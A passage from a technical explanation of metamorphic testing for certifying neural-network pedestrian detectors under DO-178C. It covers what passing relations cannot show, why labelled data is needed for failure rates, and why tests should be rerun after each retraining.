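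For conventional code, engineers can write a metamorphic relation as a requirement and trace tests to it in the usual way. This helps where the correct output is hard to calculate, as in route planning. The tests then count towards structural coverage, which DO-178C measures with requirements-based tests.

Passing metamorphic relations cannot show that a system has no unintended behaviour. The relations test only properties that someone thought of, and no coverage measure for neural networks reliably identifies the untested ones. The network that ignores people in yellow raincoats would satisfy the 2 cm relation for every one of them. The applicant needs other evidence against these errors, such as labelled images of people in unusual clothes or a verified detector that checks the network.

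Metamorphic tests also cannot give a failure rate, for the reason given in the comparison with labelled examples. If the safety case needs a rate of missed pedestrians, some of the evidence has to come from labelled data.

Retraining can alter any of a network's outputs, so metamorphic test results for the old weights are also weak evidence about the new ones. Sridhar and colleagues would require recertification after a change of more than 30% in the distribution of the data or in the model's architecture. That threshold is hard to defend for a safety-critical detector, because a small amount of new training data can change which pedestrians it detects. Rerunning the stored relations after each retraining is safer.
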